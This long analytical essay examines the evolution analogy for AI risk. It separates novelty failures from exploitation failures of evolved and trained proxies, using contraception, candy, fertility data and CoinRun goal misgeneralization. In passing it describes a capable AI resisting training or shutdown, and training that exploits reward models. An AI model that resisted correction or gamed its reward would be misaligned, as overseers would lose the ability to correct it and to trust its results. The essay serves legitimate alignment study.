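# Novelty, exploitation and the evolution argument for AI risk

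## The evolution argument and the two ways an evolved drive can fail

The evolution argument uses human evolution as an analogy for the risks of advanced AI. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, the argument goes, but humans then invented contraception. Developers shape AI systems by training, so a trained system may likewise drop the goal of its training once it is capable enough to have other options. Some researchers consider human history the best available evidence of what happens when a mind's abilities outgrow the process that made it. Others think we can learn almost nothing from the comparison.

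Human drives go wrong for two different reasons, which makes the dispute harder to follow. The world may change so that an old motivation no longer has its old effect, or a person or company may search for and find things that trigger the motivation. Contraception and rich food are both used as examples, often together, but they support different conclusions about AI.

### How selection builds a proxy

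Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies its relatives pass on. No ancestral human had the concept. Selection instead favoured motivations that tended to raise fitness in the conditions of the time, such as hunger, sexual desire and a liking for sweet things. Each of these evolved drives is a proxy, meaning something an organism pursues, or an engineer measures, in place of the real target because the two usually go together.

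Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discusses the evolution of taste in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, while leaves and nuts reliably supplied micronutrients. People who liked sugar ate more of this scarce food and had more children, so the liking spread to everyone over thousands of generations. The taste bud is a molecular sensor that detects sugar and, through the brain's reinforcement circuitry, makes the person want more food of that kind. It evolved because this helped people reproduce, but it does not calculate whether eating a particular food will do so.

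The essay's title draws on a claim by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that people carry out their adaptations regardless of what those adaptations now lead to. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste adjusted to promote fitness, someone whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which does not happen.

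Psychologists call the general problem evolutionary mismatch. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) describes a psychological mechanism as a rule that turns cues from the environment into behaviour. For food, the rule is roughly to eat the sweetest thing available. It served people well when the sweetest things were fruit, yams and honey, but the same rule now leads them to soda. The rule still works as it did, but the environment changed faster than selection could revise the rule. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) notes that even farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, covers less than 1% of human existence.

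### From selection to training

In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares compares AI training to natural selection and the trained AI to a human. Early apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of their genes, since they could not reason about genes. Humans can, but they did not start calculating fitness. They invented condoms, and they resist anyone who would take away their enjoyment of good food. Behaviour that had seemed aimed at reproduction was only ever aimed at things that correlated with it.

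Soares expects something similar of AI. He predicts a "sharp left turn", the moment when an AI's abilities extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists the many replies to this prediction, including Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

In machine learning, a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later is usually called distribution shift. Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that many safety failures come from wrong behaviour under such a shift. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, uses two models. The policy is the AI model whose behaviour the developers are training, and the reward model scores the policy's outputs during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence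 Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the standard way to build the reward model, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score.

One can compare an evolved drive to whatever motivations training leaves inside the AI, as Soares does, or to the reward model. Selection itself used no model of fitness, since it depended only on whether organisms reproduced. But taste buds and their circuitry do something close to a reward model's job, because they rate food and the rating steers later behaviour. If the drive is compared to the reward model, the worry is over-optimization, which means training past the point where a higher score still means better output.

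### A test for telling the failures apart

A *novelty failure* occurs when a proxy stops tracking its target because inputs or options are new, though nobody is searching for ways to trigger the proxy. An *exploitation failure* occurs when a proxy stops tracking its target because some party or process searches for inputs that trigger it. The two can be told apart by considering whether the failure would still occur in the same world without the searcher. If so, novelty was enough to cause it; otherwise, the search was necessary.

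The test works only if removing the searcher also removes what the search produced. If every confectioner retired tomorrow, the recipes would remain and people would keep eating candy, so the test would wrongly classify candy as a pure novelty failure. The right comparison is with a world where nobody had ever tuned a product to the human palate, but where things that came about for other reasons, such as electric light or window glass, still exist.

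Some animals show clearly how novelty alone can make an evolved drive fail. Yong and colleagues describe moths that orient by natural light at night and end up circling street lamps, migrating thrushes that fly into windows, and male jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles because a bottle exaggerates the colour, gloss and size of a female. Nobody designed the lamps to attract moths or the bottles to attract beetles, so these drives can fail even when nothing is searching for ways to exploit them.

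The bottle is a superstimulus for the beetle, meaning that it triggers an evolved drive more strongly than anything in the ancestral environment did. A superstimulus can be designed, but the bottle's effect on the beetle is an accident, so the strength of a stimulus does not determine which kind of failure it causes.

The cuckoo is a clear example of an exploitation failure. Li and colleagues mention cuckoo chicks whose loud begging gets a mother bird to feed them ahead of her own young. No cuckoo planned this, but over generations selection favoured the calls that worked best on the host. Selection counts as a search here because candidates vary and the ones that trigger the drive more strongly persist. Without that search, the host would be feeding her own chicks. Cases like this are why the definition mentions a process as well as a party. In AI training, too, an algorithm can do the searching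 without anyone intending the result.

Li and colleagues draw a related distinction. In their terms, mismatch is "forced" when a new environment is imposed on an organism, and "hijacked" when the organism prefers a novel stimulus to those its mechanism evolved to process. They list candy and the cuckoo chick as hijacked. Because the criterion is the organism's preference, the beetle's attraction to the bottle would presumably count as hijacked too, even though nothing is exploiting the beetle.

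Machines can be open to deliberate exploitation and still handle novel inputs fairly well. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that image models are vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool them) in cases where a human would not be. The same models may still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data.

### Contraception

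Sexual desire raised fitness because sex led to children often enough. A condom leaves the desire intact but cuts the link to children. Even if nobody looked for ways to arouse people, as pornographers, advertisers and dating app designers do, couples would still want sex, and those with a condom could still have it without conceiving. The failure doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the desire, so contraception is a novelty failure.

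Li and colleagues distinguish mismatches in which a mechanism's inputs have changed from those in which the consequences of its output have changed. A beer bottle is an example of a changed input. With a condom, the inputs can be ordinary, including the same partner and the same attraction, but the consequence of sex changes. They also list birth control among the mismatches that lower reproductive fitness while giving people something they want. "Failure" here means failure by the standard of the genes, even though the couple may be happy with the result.

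People did search for contraceptives. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* notes that our evolved psychology itself created the medical technologies that let people plan when to reproduce. But the inventors were looking for ways to prevent pregnancy, and arousing people more does not make a contraceptive better. The test removes searches for triggers, so it does not remove the inventors' work. It is harder to say whether people who seek the pleasure without the pregnancy are exploiting their own drives. That would be self-directed search, in which an agent looks for whatever most strongly satisfies its own goals, and it does not fit neatly with either the moth or the cuckoo.

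### The candy bar

Candy involves both novelty and exploitation, and Yudkowsky describes both within a few lines of *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, also from 2007. A candy bar is novel because it holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment, which puts it far outside the range over which selection calibrated human taste. It also exploits that taste, because somebody has reverse-engineered tastiness, working back from the palate to an artificial product that matches it.

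Yudkowsky argues that competition drives the engineering. A seller gains by making a product slightly more tempting than the leading rival's (he says 5%), and this incentive remains even when the product is more tempting than anything in nature or starts to harm the buyer. No equally strong incentive makes the food healthy, because buyers cannot taste whether it is. Video games are his extreme example, and he mentions players who died after days without rest. A games company benefits when its players keep their jobs and can pay for subscriptions, but he argues that a company whose game is 5% more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers. These numbers are illustrative, and he offers no data for them. A commenter under the essay had never bought *World of Warcraft*, an online game, because they strongly suspected they would become addicted. If enough potential addicts do the same,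 the most addictive games lose sales.

Writers on food also describe a mixture of novelty and exploitation. Yong and colleagues write that companies hijack the preference for sweetness by mass-producing unhealthy food, and *Old Minds, New Marketplaces* argues that marketing exploits evolved food preferences that are now out of date. Yudkowsky's essay on taste buds includes both causes when it describes the modern setting as cheap chocolate plus a constant bombardment of advertisements.

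If sellers had never tuned their products, much of the overeating would probably remain. Farming and refining would still have made sugar and fat cheap, and a rule of eating the sweetest thing on offer would still lead many people to eat more than is good for them. But some of the overeating would disappear, because there would be no advertising and no recipes refined against sales figures. Even cheap sugar is not entirely separate from this tuning, since people refined sugar partly because it tasted good. Overeating therefore has more than one cause, and it is more useful to ask which contributes most than whether tuning is the cause.

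The harm prevented by removing each cause of overeating can add up to more than the total harm, because the causes make each other worse. New ingredients, for example, give sellers more options to search through when they tune their products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overeating does 10 units of harm today, would do 4 with cheap ingredients but no tuning, and would do 1 if sellers still tuned their products but had only fruit and honey to work with. Removing the tuning would prevent 6 units and removing the cheap ingredients would prevent 9, for a sum of 15. On these numbers, most of the harm depends on the tuning, and most of it also depends on the new ingredients. Finding the real numbers would take something like a comparison between societies with equally cheap sugar and very different amounts of marketing.

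The answer affects how people should respond to the problem. A failure caused only by novelty doesn't change when people try to fix it. Once they learn that lamps trap moths, they can shade the lamps, and no one will respond by building a lamp that attracts moths even more. But a seller who loses customers to a warning label has a strong incentive to find something else that tempts them.

### Who plays whom

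When the evolution argument is applied to AI, the roles humans play differ between novelty and exploitation. In exploitation, they also depend on whether it happens during training or after release.

| Reading | Human case | AI case | Who or what searches for triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A person finds contraception | The trained AI finds options that its training did not contain | Nobody |
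| Exploitation during training | A food company tunes its products to an evolved taste | The policy is the food company; the reward model is the taste | The training process, acting through the policy |
| Exploitation in use | A seller tempts a customer | The deployed AI is the customer; an attacker is the seller | The attacker |

The AI that people interact with has different roles in different rows of this table. When it meets new options or an attacker, it is in the human's position, and its own drives fail. When it is trained against a reward model, it is in the company's position, and the reward model, which stands in for human judgement, fails. An argument that switches between rows can confuse cases where the AI is exploited with cases where it is the exploiter.

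Exploitation, in the sense used here, does not require a policy to search for anything or to actively manipulate the proxy. Training tries many outputs and strengthens whatever scores well, so it can come upon a reward model's blind spots much as the cuckoos came upon the right call. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reserve the word "adversarial" for a policy that does actively manipulate the proxy, and they judged the models in their experiments too weak to do so.

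### Earlier versions of the distinction

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, drew a similar distinction. Dai suggested that human values may share two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems: trouble under distribution shift and trouble with adversarial examples. The first resulting problem is that well-meaning AI systems could give people so much power, or put them in such novel situations, that their values no longer apply or give essentially random answers. The second is that AI systems serving someone else could deliberately try to change people's values. Dai thought the attacker would have the advantage, since it is easy to check whether a target has been persuaded and hard to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

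Dai classifies the cases by whether anyone intended harm, while the counterfactual test classifies them by whether the failure depends on a search, so the two can give different results. One of Dai's examples is a helpful AI that tries to work out what people most want and, in effect, searches for inputs that their values handle badly. Nobody intends any harm, so Dai counts this as an accident. But the failure would not happen without the search, so the counterfactual test counts it as exploitation. In the discussion that followed, one researcher doubted the parallel with machines, because people can reason explicitly and may notice when they are facing something like an adversarial example. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but thought the check was unlikely to hold against optimization much stronger than other humans can apply.

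Machine-learning researchers have tended to group the two problems together. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) puts both resilience to adversaries and resilience to unusual situations under the heading "robustness".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers a finer classification. Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen, and two of them bear on evolved drives. In the extremal type, selection for the proxy pushes things into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The paper's simplest model of a change in regime has a goal $G$ and a measure $M$, with $G = M + x$ when $M$ is at or below a threshold $a$, and $G = M + y$ above it. Someone who has only seen values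 below $a$ can learn the relationship there perfectly and still be wrong about every value above $a$. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. In the adversarial type, an agent with different goals causes the collapse.

Novelty corresponds only loosely to extremal failure, and exploitation to adversarial failure. In an extremal failure, someone or something optimizes the proxy, and as *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, optimization carries you outside the range where the correlation exists. But nothing had pushed the moth's light-seeking to an extreme before the street lamp went up, and a couple using a condom need not be having an unusual amount of sex. The adversarial type is closer to exploitation, but it requires an agent with its own goals, and a lineage of cuckoos has none.

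Manheim and Garrabrant also note that their types often occur together, and that an adversary can work by creating extremal effects. The candy seller does this to make sales, moving the customer's diet into a range where sweetness is no longer a sign of nourishment.

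## Contraception and the argument from new options

Soares's argument has no candy seller in it. As he tells the story, people became able to reason, found new ways of getting what they already liked, and left fitness behind without anyone tempting them to. One can write the argument as five numbered premises, although the last is really a conclusion with some support of its own:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, so fitness was its standard of success.
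2. Selection gave humans proxies for fitness, such as hunger and sexual desire, and did not give them fitness as a goal.
3. General intelligence opened options that had not existed while selection was shaping those proxies.
4. With the new options available, people went on following the proxies, and fitness lost out. (*This premise needs a failure with no exploiter.*)
5. A sufficiently capable AI will depart from the goals of its training in the same way.

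Premise 4 is marked because of the conclusion Soares wants to draw from it. If companies had lured people away from having children, human history would be evidence that a drive can fail when somebody profits from its failure. But in Soares's prediction, the AI's developers are trying to keep it well behaved, and its behaviour changes because it can now do more, not because anyone is luring it.

Yudkowsky explained in 2007, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, why selection would take the route in premise 2. Brains that learned from rewards such as food and sex existed for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. When human ancestors began to reason about them, they reasoned about how to get more of the same rewards, which took much less change than rebuilding the brain around a goal of fitness. Yudkowsky thinks a mind with that goal is possible in principle, and that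 it would have sex only to reproduce.

Soares bases premise 5 on a difference between abilities and goals. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as every sum about bags of apples relies on arithmetic. He calls this an attractor well, meaning that a system that starts to reason well tends to get better at it. He sees no similar well that draws a system's goals towards those of its developers. A capable system also has reasons to resist some of its training, since it can achieve little if its operators shut it down.

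Soares illustrates his argument with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives given in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy, but the AI then becomes much more capable and stops behaving well. Soares therefore does not treat good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He concedes that this leaves sceptics with little evidence before it is too late, though he says that he could change his mind if the technical understanding of intelligence improved, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. The argument thus relies more on the human precedent than it would if experiments could settle the matter.

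### Options that keep arriving

Most people like having children, which looks like a problem for premise 4. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people compete for promotions and places at famous universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery and makes the person immune to disease. They expect parents would be delighted for their children to have it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes. They add that whenever a technology has let people get more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, humanity has taken it. They think an AI that cared about friendliness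 as humans care about fitness would eventually invent something that did to friendliness what birth control did to fitness.

The DNA treatment is a guess about how people would react, so it clarifies premise 4 without adding evidence for it. The claim about past technologies is too sweeping, since some communities, such as the Amish, refuse much technology and have large families. But the supplement makes an important change to the argument. It describes a gap between the proxies and fitness that keeps widening as technology improves, whereas Soares's 2022 essay can be read as describing a single break, when humans became clever enough to invent condoms.

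Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, gives a mechanism for this in his January 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Human knowledge grows because people generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Humans have repeated this process for 100,000 years with roughly the same brains, and it has given them choices that their ancestors never faced. Byrnes calls the result a self-generated distribution shift, in contrast to shifts that come from outside, such as a colder climate or the arrival of a new species. Abilities survive the shift because feedback from the world corrects false beliefs and plans that do not work, but it does not correct goals in this way.

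If Byrnes is right, premise 3 should say that intelligence *keeps* opening options, and no test before an AI's release could cover all of them. In January 2025, he thought that publicly available models did not yet run the full loop to any significant degree. Models have advanced a great deal in the almost two years since.

Byrnes doesn't much like the comparison with evolution, though, and would rather compare the genome to programmers' code and a person's lifetime of learning to an AI's training. He replaces natural selection with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high fitness. Ev gives them an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food, tests them in Africa, leaves, and returns in 2025. She finds people taking Ozempic because they dislike their hunger drive and using hormonal birth control because they dislike how she designed their reproductive systems.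 Byrnes concludes only that Ev would be surprised, and that the programmers of future AI may be surprised too, perhaps unpleasantly. He also grants that Ev ignored her humans for 100,000 years, whereas programmers can supervise their AIs.

Byrnes mentions that Ev would have had some warning, because some forms of contraception already existed in her test environment. This weakens contraception as an example of a new option.

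### How new contraception is

Premise 3 requires options that were absent while selection was acting. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, says that people had equivalents of the condom at least 5,000 years ago and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. He gives no source for this, and we can't tell from it how well the methods worked. Withdrawal, however, needs no equipment or herbs, and modern researchers have measured how well it works.

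Rossi and Valente (2026), in *Contraceptive access, fertility and well-being in lower income countries*, report estimates of 13 to 22 pregnancies a year for every 100 women whose partners use withdrawal. Male condoms, in typical use, have a rate of 5 to 18. With no method, about 85 women in 100 become pregnant, so withdrawal prevents roughly three-quarters of pregnancies or more. Over one year, the condom is a modest improvement on withdrawal, which couples could always have used.

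Implants, which are among the newest methods, lead to about one pregnancy a year for every 1,000 women who use them. If these yearly rates stayed constant for ten years, a couple would have a 76% to 92% chance of at least one unplanned pregnancy with withdrawal and about a 1% chance with an implant. The real difference is probably smaller, since people who keep using a method tend to get better at it. Withdrawal let premodern couples have fewer children, but they couldn't have sex for decades and be fairly confident of having none, as couples using an implant can.

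Large falls in fertility were possible before implants or even cheap rubber condoms were available. Births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before they fell in most of Europe, and historians attribute this mainly to withdrawal and abstinence within marriage. Pritchett (1994) points out in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* that European countries around 1800 averaged about 31 births a year per 1,000 people, close to the figure for lower-middle-income countries in 1990. This comparison is rough because birth rates depend on a population's age structure and on when people marry. Sweden and Norway had lower birth rates than France at the time, probably more because of late marriage than birth control.

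The most detailed study of the later decline is the European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale directed at Princeton University from the 1960s. Its researchers traced fertility within marriage province by province. In most provinces outside France, the lasting fall began in the decades around 1900. The provinces differed widely in wealth, schooling and child mortality when their declines began, but those that shared a language or a religion often began at about the same time. In their 1979 summary of the findings, John Knodel and Etienne van de Walle added that much of the population had probably not practised family limitation before the decline, even though many births may have been unwanted. Economic historians have since criticized the project's statistics, partly because averages for whole provinces can hide large local differences.

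If Knodel and van de Walle are right, the idea of stopping after a certain number of children was new. A couple in 1700 had the physical means to stop but perhaps did not think of it as something married people did. Ideas can be options too, and Byrnes's version of premise 3 explicitly includes them, so this history is compatible with the premise, although it makes the condom a poor example of it.

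### Supply and desire

Economists and demographers still disagree about whether people in poorer countries have large families because they cannot get contraception or because they want many children. The answer affects premise 4 because it would show which evolved drive no longer reliably promotes fitness.

Pritchett argued that fertility differs between countries almost entirely because women want different numbers of children. He compared each country's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, with a "desired" rate that leaves out births beyond the family size each woman said she wanted. Differences in the desired rate accounted for about 90% of the differences in actual fertility, and the two rose almost one for one. Because women may tell a survey that they wanted the children they already have, Pritchett repeated the analysis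 using answers about whether they wanted *more* children, which should not have this bias, and got nearly the same result. He argued that a contraceptive costs so little compared with a child that its price hardly affects the decision.

In *The Impact of Population Policies*, Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994) agreed with Pritchett that social and economic conditions matter a great deal, but disagreed that family planning programmes have only a small effect. Pritchett had cited some of Guilkey's work to support his case. Others who stress the supply of contraception point out that actual fertility has fallen much further than wanted fertility, and that 20% to 40% of women of reproductive age in low-income countries want to avoid pregnancy soon but use no contraception. Pritchett replies to the second point that in many surveys only a quarter to a third of these women give cost, availability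 or lack of knowledge as their main reason. N-IUSSP's *Fertility transitions in the global South* adds that some studies may understate the role of desired fertility, because women who want fewer children also try harder to avoid pregnancy.

The best evidence that supplying contraceptives lowers fertility comes from Matlab, a district of Bangladesh where a programme that began in 1977 reduced fertility by about 25%. But the programme also provided health care for children, and it cost around ten times as much as a typical one. An earlier project there delivered free pills and condoms to people's homes, but in its second year fertility was slightly higher than in the comparison area.

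Recent randomized trials mostly support Pritchett. In rural Burkina Faso, researchers made all medical contraception free for three years and found no effect on births. In the control group, 62% of women had a child, and the trial was large enough to rule out a fall of more than 4 percentage points. Trials in Ethiopia and Zambia also found no significant fall in births. A trial in Malawi cut the birth rate over two years from 9% to 5%, but its participants had recently given birth and were also offered counselling and help with transport. Rossi and Valente review all these trials and find no strong evidence that making contraceptives cheaper and more available substantially reduces fertility on its own.

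They also warn against assuming that taking contraception away would have equally little effect, and its removal is the more relevant comparison for premise 4. To know whether contraception caused the failure, we would have to compare the modern world with one where nobody had it. We can't learn that from trials that give a little more contraception to people who already have some access and can fall back on traditional methods.

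Still, the evidence suggests that sexual desire plays a smaller part than the condom example implies. Suppose a couple want two children and stop at two. The drive that fails to maximize the spread of their genes may be their wish for children, or the way they weigh that wish against everything else they want. This doesn't require an exploiter, because the couple are responding to how cities, schooling and paid work change what children cost and what parents give up to have them.

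Fertility declines caused by coercion don't belong in the argument, because they are little evidence of what people do when they follow their own drives. For example, Rossi and Valente cite an estimate that one of the strictest population policies accounts for about half of China's fertility decline in the 1970s.

### Present fertility, and the sale of alternatives to children

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that more than two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below the replacement level, the rate at which a population eventually stops growing or shrinking.

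Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University think global fertility has now fallen below replacement level. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, the UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23, while they calculate at most 2.19 from newer birth registrations. They put global replacement at about 2.20, higher than the usual 2.1, to allow for differences between countries in mortality and in the ratio of boys to girls. They say the gap is within measurement error. Some middle-income countries are much more clearly below replacement, such as Colombia, with a rate of 1.01 in 2025, and Thailand, with 0.87. At Thailand's rate, each generation would be only about 40% as large as the one before it. Where nearly all children already survive, looking after each child better can't make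 up for a shortfall of that size, though in other cases it may let parents who have fewer children end up with as many descendants.

The cause of the decline affects the mark on premise 4. Yudkowsky's 2007 argument about candy and video games suggests one possible cause. The sellers he described also compete for the time and money that people might have spent on children, and nobody has a comparable incentive to make parenthood more tempting. Byrnes notices the same drift among the things that would surprise Ev, since ice cream, social media, puppies and virtual friends all appeal to innate drives more directly than what came before. If so, part of the fall in births would be an exploitation failure, though an indirect one, because the game company wants its customers' leisure time and has no interest in whether they have children.

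The timing limits how much of the decline this could explain. Fertility fell in France in the 1790s and across most of Europe by the 1930s, before anyone could tune a video game or a social media feed to its users. The recent fall is harder to judge. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered smartphones, housing costs, economic uncertainty and changing norms, and found none of them sufficient alone. In their paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they speculate that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If they are right, most of the decline is a novelty failure, because long schooling and demanding careers would still compete with children in a world without advertising. Sellers could still have caused part of the decline, and no one seems to have measured how much. Soares's argument can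 use only the part that sellers did not cause.

### Cannell: humans as a success

Cannell thinks premise 4 is false. By his estimate, if a typical great ape species scores 1 for reproductive success, humans score more than 10,000. He accuses Soares of criticizing a detail of evolution's design while ignoring the result. He adds that some people consciously aim to have descendants, and he suspects that the old nobility's talk of bloodlines reflected such a drive. If the other mechanisms that lead people to reproduce began to fail too often, the genes of people with this drive would spread. He also argues that if intelligence usually broke the link to reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of other clever species that had died out. We have found none, but we would also find none if no other species had ever become clever enough.

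His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whether or not the species becomes more numerous. The commenter TekhneMakre illustrates this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, even if the species dies out as a result.

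A simple model shows why. Let $p$ be the share of the population that carries A, and assume that offspring inherit their parent's version. Each non-carrier leaves $f(p)$ offspring, where $f$ falls as A spreads, and each carrier leaves $(1+s)f(p)$, where $s$ is a small advantage. In the next generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = (1+s)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The harm to the species, $f(p)$, has cancelled out. With a 1% advantage, gene A spreads from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population in about 1,400 generations, however much damage it does, provided the species lasts that long.

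Cannell answers that the exact definition matters only if it makes humans count as a failure, and that selection among larger groups works against genes like A. TekhneMakre thinks such group selection is weak compared with selection within a species. TekhneMakre also objects to taking an extreme result of a search and declaring it the goal, because by that standard no search could ever miss its target.

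The two sides use different versions of premise 1. If fitness means total numbers, Cannell is right about the record so far, and premise 4 becomes a forecast that depends on what happens after the population peaks. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056, while the UN's main projection is 10.3 billion in 2084. If fitness means relative frequency, a whole species cannot succeed or fail, because one gene's gain is another's loss. Premise 4 then has to mean that individuals knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. The empty waiting rooms at sperm banks are good evidence for that, but it is a much less alarming claim. It would support a version of premise 5 in which AI systems pass up chances to do what their training rewarded, but it would not indicate how bad the consequences would be.

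Selection may eventually restore the link, because groups that have many children replace groups that have few. One of Cannell's commenters made this point, and another replied that culture can change behaviour much faster than selection can change genes. On this view, premise 4 needs the qualifier "for now", though that period could last for many generations.

### Sotala: many targets and an old link

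Kaj Sotala, whom Byrnes also discusses, objects to premise 1's idea that selection had a single standard. When factory smoke blackened English cities, selection favoured dark peppered moths, and when the air cleared it favoured light ones again. Sotala says that selection targeted colour both times, and that fitness is just our measure of how strongly it did so. Similarly, selection made humans enjoy sex, want children and want to look after them, and people still do all three. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children.

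Accepting this would change both premises 1 and 2. The drives would be what selection was selecting, rather than proxies for something else. Premise 5 would then support the opposite conclusion, since humans have kept the traits that selection gave them even as their abilities grew.

One critic answered that the moths' colour did not change at random. Selection favoured whichever colour helped moths survive and breed, so it is fair to treat survival and breeding as the common target. The critic also pointed out that, in the evolution argument, the drives stay the same while their consequences change, so the argument never required the drives to vanish. Sotala accepted this modest version, in which an AI trained towards a goal in one setting may not keep serving that goal in another. Sotala rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect a *catastrophic* departure.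 The remaining disagreement is therefore about the size of the effect in premise 5.

Sotala also objects that sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, since a newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so contraception did not suddenly break a working link between sex and reproduction. Foragers limited their families by infanticide and neglect; in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended that way. Farmers wanted more children because children could work. Sotala argues that humans have always weighed children against other things, and that the modern decline in birth rates may be the same weighing under new conditions.

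This is a strong objection to the condom story. It fits Pritchett's results and, fairly well, the European decline, although Knodel and van de Walle's finding suggests that many couples had not been deliberately limiting their families before the decline began. But a rule can stay the same while its effect on fitness changes, as happened with the taste for sweetness. A forager who could carry only one small child on the move, and who gave up a newborn to keep an older one alive, may well have left more descendants as a result. A couple in Bangkok who stop at one child because school fees are high would almost certainly have left more by having a second. If the forager and the couple are following the same evolved rule, premise 4's claim that fitness lost out with no exploiter involved can still stand. But the proxy that failed is then the rule for weighing children against other wants, and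 it may have begun to fail well before anyone sold a reliable contraceptive.

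## AI systems that fail in new situations with nobody attacking them

Premise 5 of the evolution argument is a forecast about AI systems more capable than today's, so no experiment can settle it yet. But AI systems already encounter situations their training did not cover, and researchers have recorded what some of them did. The simplest case is from a video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

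Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few, but the program always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably.

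The researchers then put the coin in random places within the agent's reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, moving right had always led to the coin, and this was apparently easier to learn than going after the coin itself.

How often this happens is hard to measure, because an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in many levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. That small advantage may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

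When Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies for reaching the coin.

They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$. The first treats the path as the work of an agent with some goal, and averages over the possible reward functions $R$, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

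$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, does the same for devices that follow some rule without pursuing a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

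The distinction matters because the usual remedy for incompetence can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a policy plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, better predictions about the world help it pursue the wrong thing more competently.

The researchers chose the new levels knowing that the coin would no longer always be at the right-hand edge. But they placed the coins at random and did not adjust them to fool this particular agent. A level designer who had never heard of the agent could have caused the same failure, so it is a novelty failure. The agent had the same moves available as before, but it failed on new inputs because of what it had learned to pursue. As with contraception, an old behaviour no longer had its old result. But people invented the condom themselves, whereas the agent was more like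 the moth at the street lamp because someone else had changed its surroundings.

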